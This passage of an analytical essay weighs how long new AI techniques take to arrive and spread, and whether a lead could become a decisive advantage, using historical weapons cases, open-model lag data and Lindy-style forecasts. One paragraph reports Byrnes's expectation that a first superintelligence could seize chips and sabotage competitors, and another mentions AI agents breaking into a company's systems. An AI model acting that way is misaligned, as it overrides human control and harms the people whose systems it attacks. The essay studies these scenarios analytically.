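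After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed by it and moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this strange, because one product should not change anyone's opinion of AI's whole future. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not refute their thesis. A better test is how long organisations take to put a new ability to use.

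The two sides disagree most about whether AI will remain a tool that people have to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future, in a passage that the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes. Byrnes expects AI to become such an agent. He points out that a person given an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot learns to use it within hours, without anyone running a research project first, and expects future AI to do the same. Such an AI would remove much of the delay from retraining staff and redesigning jobs, but people or machines would still have to build the robots, factories and power stations.

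### What the spread of a technology adds to the date

Suppose the idea for a new technique appears in five years and takes another 3.5 years to reach its first practical use, the median for the recent AI techniques. If first use is enough, a decisive advantage becomes possible around 2035. If the technique must also spread, and that takes another 18 years, the median Gross and colleagues found, the date moves to 2053.

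People who think wide use is necessary for a decisive advantage can therefore expect a delay of decades without relying on premise 3 or 4. LLMs came into wide public use with ChatGPT in 2022. Even if LLMs needed no further breakthrough, 18 years of spreading from that date would last until 2040.

### Why the atomic bomb came quickly

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a weapon that mattered from its first use. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nuclei had split. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945, less than seven years after the discovery.

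The lag was short partly because physicists could show on paper that a bomb was feasible. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. The figure was much too low, but it helped persuade first the British government and then the American one to take the idea seriously.

The other reason was money. The American project cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. Its managers built plants for three ways of separating uranium-235, built reactors to make plutonium, and developed two bomb designs, all at the same time, without waiting to find out which method worked best.

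The lag is longer if measured from 1933, when Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. He did not know which element would sustain one, and nobody could have built a bomb without knowing that. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in understanding may now be delaying the next AI technique.

A promising AI technique would probably attract money as quickly as the atomic bomb did. However, AI researchers have no theory that can predict how well a new design will work at full size, so they have to experiment. A small neural network can at least show some promise, whereas a bomb with too little uranium does not explode at all. Money alone does not guarantee a short lag. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but seven decades of research into fusion power have not yet produced a commercial power station.

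### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. During those four years it tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, even though only the United States had the bomb.

The United States had only nine atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures its government later declassified. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, and its leaders rejected proposals for a preventive war.

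If Harmon's committee was right, the United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon and still lacked a decisive advantage. The bomb had much more effect on Japan, which had already lost its navy and most of its allies. Japan surrendered within days of the second bomb, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war that same week contributed to the surrender.

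### Tanks and aircraft carriers

Britain was the first country to use tanks, on the Somme in September 1916, where many broke down before they reached the German lines. The most famous tank victory came 24 years later, when Germany invaded France in May 1940 and France asked for an armistice within six weeks. France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some of the French ones had thicker armour and larger guns. But Germany grouped its tanks in fast divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios, while France had spread many of its tanks among slower infantry units.

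Britain also completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. Japan was the first to show what a large group of carriers could do, when six of them launched about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Its advantage lasted six months, until American aircraft sank four of the six carriers at the Battle of Midway. American shipyards then built new carriers much faster than Japan could.

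| Technology | First use in war, or first ship | First use on a scale that changed a war | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Britain, 1916 | Germany, 1940 | 24 |
| Full-deck aircraft carrier | Britain, 1918 | Japan, 1941 | 23 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | United States, 1945 | 0 |

Ding and Dafoe class both nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers as narrow technologies, but a narrow technology does not always bring power quickly. Two nuclear bombs and a few specially equipped aircraft were enough to destroy two cities. Navies needed two decades of practice before carriers could transform a war, because carriers depended on trained pilots, new tactics and admirals willing to rely on aircraft.

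### The catch-up condition

These cases suggest a more general version of Bostrom's comparison. A technological lead can become a decisive advantage only if

conversion time < catch-up time

The conversion time runs from when the leader first operates the technology until it can overcome all its rivals together. The catch-up time runs from the same point until the rivals can prevent this. A good defence or a credible threat of retaliation may be enough, even if the rivals don't match the leader.

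The Soviet Union caught up on the atomic bomb in four years, before the United States had enough bombs for a decisive advantage. Converting electricity into an advantage took decades, and so did catching up. Slow conversion can still lead to a decisive advantage if rivals are slower, but it gives them years to notice the danger and form alliances.

For AI, the best available measure of catch-up time is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI measured this lag on its index of AI capabilities for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

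Four months is probably an underestimate. Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the comparison. When Epoch required a higher central estimate instead, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag about eight months. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly.

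Developers can also use a model privately before they release it. Three months of private use would lengthen a lag of four to eight months to between seven and eleven. A company or state would then have less than a year to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. Doing so would be far quicker than the development of tank or carrier warfare, and quicker than the United States managed with the bomb.

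Other leading companies trail the leader by less than open models do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within about two months of one another and differ by about two points on Epoch's index. The lag of open models is therefore most useful for estimating how far behind other countries would be if the American government took control of all three companies.

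A rival that downloads a model gets the leader's software but not its chips. With a tenth as many chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes export controls on advanced chips as one way American policymakers hope to preserve their lead. It questions the assumption behind such policies that a temporary lead will bring a lasting advantage.

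### Secrecy, acceleration and attack

A secret new technique could make catching up take much longer. Developers of today's leading LLMs know roughly how their competitors' models work and can train their own models on those models' published answers. They could do neither if the technique's existence were secret.

Secrets may not last. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave its plans to the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1949 American intelligence still thought 1953 the most likely year for the first Soviet test, so the United States badly overestimated its lead. Every other government had also learned from the bomb's use that such a weapon was possible.

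Secrecy would be especially important for the technique Byrnes expects, because it would need few chips. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. He also expects training to be quick, so a leak could cut the catch-up time from years to weeks. Byrnes still expects the first AI to have an advantage, because it could seize more chips, use them to become more capable, and sabotage its competitors.

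Faster progress can make a lead more valuable without making it longer. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival four months behind would be missing as much progress as developers now make in 40 months. This is how the few months' lead Aschenbrenner describes could become decisive. But *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a country in danger of falling behind might resort to sabotage or even missile strikes, so the leader may have less time to use its lead than the rival would need to build a similar AI.

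### Whether present AI is already enough

Cyberattacks are the most useful test of present AI, because a program can attack a computer network without waiting for factories or an army. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest on its scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to a few people.

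The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack simulated computer networks. One test is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, got as far on this test as a leading closed model from less than seven months earlier. On shorter tasks it was about four months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

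In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest advances ever from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It does not know whether open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. By October its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Anyone hoping to dominate through cyberattacks alone would therefore have only months before others could download models with similar abilities.

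AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Real targets can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and repair the flaws that let the attacker in. AI also helps with defense. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. The model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

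The same article quotes a critic who argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Epoch's work on the Firefox web browser supports this argument. GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to work out how to attack copies of Firefox that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A capable attacker could do enormous damage before the fixes are installed, but would still be far from controlling every rival.

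A technology must meet a much higher standard to overcome nuclear deterrence. Suppose an attacker's rivals have ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of disabling all ten, and about a 40% chance of leaving at least one able to fire. A submerged submarine is also hard to reach through a network. But the 40% figure would be too high if all ten shared a flaw in their software or communications, because one successful attack might then disable the whole fleet.

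An actor that had disabled its rivals' computers would still need soldiers, robots or loyal officials to control territory, and no LLM can supply these by itself. Today's AI therefore does not appear to give anyone a decisive advantage, although outsiders cannot fully test what companies and governments keep secret.

This does not prove premise 3. The leader could use cyberattacks to delay rivals' AI projects or steal their research, giving it more time to build weapons and robots. Better LLMs might make such attacks more reliable, and larger factories might supply the robots, without any new fundamental technique.

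## Estimating the wait for a technique nobody has invented

Deep learning's 26-year lag began when researchers published the idea. If nobody has yet thought of the next fundamental technique, the wait for the idea, W, comes before any such lag. The historical record doesn't contain W, so forecasters estimate it from how long the field has gone without a successor to its present methods. The same simple rule can give a median wait of 4 years or 68 years, depending on the starting date and whether forecasters count years or research effort.

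### Lindy's law

Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that what has lasted a given time will, at the median, last as long again. If a technique has gone a years without a successor, the chance that it will go more than t further years without one is

a / (a + t)

Someone who knows only the technique's age, a years, has no reason to think that today falls early or late in its era, so the share of the era that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The era will last more than t further years if and only if that share is below a/(a + t), so the probability that it lasts that long is a/(a + t).

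On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to the transformer, which was nine years old in 2026. The rule gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important successor, and a one in four chance of one within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a one in four chance of one within about five. He points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI think it will take about three to five years, so even someone who thinks AGI needs a new technique should take such dates seriously.

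The rule gives just as much weight to very long waits. It implies a 25% chance that the transformer will have no successor for more than 27 years, and a 10% chance that it will have none for more than 81. For deep learning, it implies a 25% chance of a wait longer than 48 years. Alexander uses the rule to show that a short wait is quite likely, but a defender of the objection could cite the long waits with equal justification.

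The estimate also depends on whether Lindy's law is stated in terms of the median or the average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien civilisations might emit detectable signals, assumes that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to the present age. If that average equals the present age, a, the chance of waiting more than t years becomes (a/(a + t))², and the median wait for the transformer's successor drops from nine years to 3.7. The median version makes very long waits so likely that the average wait is infinite.

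### Where the count starts

The table applies the median version to four starting dates.

| Count starts with | Median wait from 2026 | One chance in four of less than | One chance in four of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | 68 years | 23 years | 204 years |
| Backpropagation paper, 1986 | 40 years | 13 years | 120 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 years | 5 years | 42 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 27 years |

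The right row depends partly on how large a change AI needs. Someone who thinks AI must abandon neural networks altogether should count from 1958, which gives a median wait of 68 years. LeCun wants a new design within deep learning, so a forecaster who agrees with him should count from 2017 instead. If AI needs only an addition on the scale of chain of thought, which Alexander dates to 2024, the median wait is two years.

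A forecaster who counts from the backpropagation paper in 1986 is estimating the wait for the next idea. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 instead gives an estimate of the wait for the next demonstration, which already includes the time the idea takes to mature. Adding another 26 years to that estimate would count the same delay twice. The choice of date doesn't depend on the size of the advance, since both dates belong to deep learning.

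### Starting from an expectation

Lindy's law uses only the technique's age. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adds a judgement of how hard the task looked at the start. He was forecasting AGI, but his method suits any invention that researchers are trying to make.

Davidson begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and before the trials start, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Davidson counts from 1956, when AI became a field, which gives 64 failures by 2020. The chance of another 16 failures, up to 2036, is then

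65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

The chance of no AGI by 2036 is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by then. Lindy's law gives the same 65/81, as a/(a + t) with a = 65 and t = 16, so it is essentially Laplace's rule applied to time.

Davidson rejects the 20% because the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He therefore lets the forecaster choose f, the chance of success in the first trial. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

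1 / (1/f + n/v)

The number v, which Davidson calls "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule has f = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson usually keeps v at 1 but sets f far lower. He looked at 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years, and at well-known mathematical conjectures, of which researchers solve about 1 in 170 each year. He settled on f = 1/300 for AGI, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

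If the starting guess f is 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of AGI only to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. That figure is low almost entirely because the starting guess is low. Davidson concludes that decades of failure are not strong evidence that AGI is still far away.

He also warns against Lindy-style reasoning. Nobody would expect a month-old building to stand for just one more month, because most buildings last much longer. The same criticism applies to the transformer. The gaps between the perceptron, the backpropagation paper, AlexNet and the transformer were 28, 26 and 5 years, an average of about 20. With f at 1/20, a forecaster in 2017 would have put the median wait for the next such advance at 19 years. After nine years without one, the median would rise to 28 years from now, three times Lindy's figure, and the chance of a successor within three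 years would be 10% instead of 25%. However, three gaps are very little evidence, and the latest is by far the shortest.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, calls the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI would be. Davidson's partial answer is to fix the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years, and then work out f for trials of any length. The result no longer depends on whether a trial is a month or a year, but the 10% is still a guess.

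Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do. His central estimate, which combines several versions of the method, was 8% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He calculated that the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Those five years brought ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, but they count as five failures if each calendar year is a trial. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the method makes little sense when people know what fraction of the work they have done. People have some evidence of that fraction for AGI but none for a technique that nobody has thought of, so the method suits W better than the question Davidson asked.

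### Counting research instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1958, so a year of today's research should count for more. Suppose each year of work by one researcher has the same chance of producing the next technique. In Lindy's formula, a then becomes all the research done so far and t the research still to come. If the total doubles every d years, the chance of waiting more than t years is

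2^(−t/d)

If research effort doubles every four years, the median wait is four years, because researchers will do as much work in that time as in the field's whole history. The chance of waiting more than 27 years falls from 25% to about 1%. The starting date hardly matters any more, because most of the work is recent. The median is 4.0 years if the count starts in 1958 and 3.4 years if it starts in 2017.

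A doubling every four years means growth of 19% a year, which is near the top of the 3% to 21% range Davidson found in estimates of annual growth in the number of AI researchers. His preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers, grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, which would double the total about every 6.4 years.

A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a similar result with a different argument. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, about half of all those who ever ask will do so during the last period in which that number doubles before AI arrives. People in 1990 could have reasoned the same way and been wrong, but this is consistent with the argument because far more people ask later.

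Most AI research improves LLMs rather than looking for a new technique, so the search for one may be going more slowly than you would expect from the total number of researchers. It could speed up suddenly if scaling stalled. If one researcher in 20 works on alternatives today and half of all researchers did so after a stall, the search would go ten times as fast.

### Harder ideas

Counting research in this way assumes a researcher today is as likely to find the next technique as one in 1958 was. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives strong reasons to doubt this. It found that research effort has risen substantially in many industries while its productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. AI researchers, too, may have already made the easier discoveries.

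Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. Chip density, for example, kept doubling because the industry hired more people. He adds that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and that AI systems may soon join them, so he regards the Lindy's law estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

His reply is reasonable, but it supports counting in years. If more researchers only make up for harder problems, they cannot also shorten the wait, and the median for the transformer's successor is nine years again rather than four. For an intermediate case, suppose AI ideas get harder as fast as chip improvements did. The difficulty of improving chips rose 18-fold over about 40 years, doubling roughly every ten. If research doubles every four years while its difficulty doubles every ten, the net gain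 is 1/4 − 1/10 = 0.15 doublings a year, and the median wait is 6.7 years.

Davidson handles the problem with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Past discoveries make new ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. If φ is below 1, A is proportional to total past research raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is −1, for example, total research has to quadruple for A to double.

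In this model, each 1% increase in total research improves the technology by a fixed percentage, so Davidson counts each 1% increase as one trial. If research grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of trials, so counting trials is effectively counting years again. But a field growing by 11% a year fits in about two and a half times as many trials per year as one growing by 4.3%, the rate at which American research as a whole grew. The extra trials raised Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

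Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of Bloom's paper, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Each doubling of a chip's density adds more transistors than all the previous doublings together, so it is not obvious that each should take the same amount of work. New AI techniques have no comparable unit, so nobody can calculate how much harder they have become to find.

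### More than one breakthrough

If AI needs several breakthroughs, as LeCun thinks, the wait is longer. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, at a known average rate of one every nine years. The chance of none within t years is e^(−t/9), and the chance of exactly one is (t/9) × e^(−t/9). The chance of none falls to one half at about 6 years, which is the median wait for one breakthrough. The sum of the two chances falls to one half at about 15 years, which is the median wait for two.

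The 6-year estimate is shorter than Lindy's 9 years because Lindy's law also allows for the true rate being much lower. With that uncertainty included, the median wait is 9 years for one breakthrough and 22 for two. The chance of having both within three years is 1 in 16, versus Alexander's 1 in 4 for one. If researchers can work on two separate problems at once, and breakthroughs on each come at a known rate of one every nine years, the median wait for both is about 11 years.

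Davidson did a similar calculation for AGI with Laplace's rule. One unmet requirement gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two gave 4% and three gave 0.8%. These figures assume that the requirements are completely independent, which he calls aggressive. Under that assumption, if AGI had 1,000 requirements and researchers had met 997 of them, their success so far would not improve the forecast for the last three.

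*New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a forecast that also treats progress as an accumulation of fundamental insights, separate from growth in computing power. All such forecasts are difficult because nobody knows how many insights are still missing. When Davidson assumed only that at least one requirement remained, his estimates stayed within about a factor of two of the simple version. The very low probabilities therefore depend on claiming to know that several independent obstacles remain.

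### From the idea to its use

After someone invents a technique, it takes more time to get it working. The next table adds three possible lags to the Lindy estimate of the wait for a successor to the transformer. One year would be extremely fast, five years is the time from the transformer to ChatGPT, and 26 years is the time from deep learning to AlexNet.

| Lag from idea to operation | If the idea comes in 2029 (one chance in four of this or earlier) | If it comes in 2035 (median) | If it comes in 2053 (one chance in four of later) |
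|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2030 | 2036 | 2054 |
| 5 years | 2034 | 2040 | 2058 |
| 26 years | 2055 | 2061 | 2079 |

The technique has a 68% chance of being in use by 2050 if the lag is five years, but no chance if the lag is 26 years, because even an idea published in 2026 would not be in use until 2052. The objection therefore depends much more on the lag than on the wait for the idea.

These dates all assume that nobody has published the idea yet, which is unlikely if ideas take a long time to reach use. Suppose that ideas that will eventually work appear at random, once every nine years on average, and that each takes 26 years to reach use. At any time, an average of about three such ideas (26/9) would be in print but not yet in use, and the chance of there being none would be e^(−26/9), or about 6%. That chance rises to 26% if the rate is as uncertain as Lindy's law implies, so the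 next technique's core idea has probably already been published. With a five-year lag and a known rate, the chance that it has been published is only 43%.

If the lag between publication and use is the same for every idea, working techniques still come into use once every nine years on average, however long the lag is. The median wait for the next one is about 6 years whether the lag is 1 year or 26. With a 26-year lag, that technique would come from a paper published around 2006.

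A forecaster in 2006 could easily have made this mistake about deep learning. The backpropagation paper was already 20 years old. If the forecaster thought that neural networks still needed an unpublished idea, and that the idea would then take 26 years to work, they would have expected nothing before 2032. AlexNet came in 2012, 26 years after the backpropagation paper.

A defender of the objection can reply that this time the idea itself is missing, as a practical way to train deep networks was in 1958. Byrnes believes something like this about the brain's learning algorithm. But then the evidence for a long delay would have to come from how long such ideas take to find, not from the 26 years between backpropagation and AlexNet.

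The defender could instead name a recent idea. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and if it is the missing technique and takes 26 years, it will come into use in 2048. That forecast is consistent and puts the technique decades away, but it depends on JEPA taking as long as deep learning did, even though deep learning researchers were short of chips and data for much of that time and JEPA's developers already have both.
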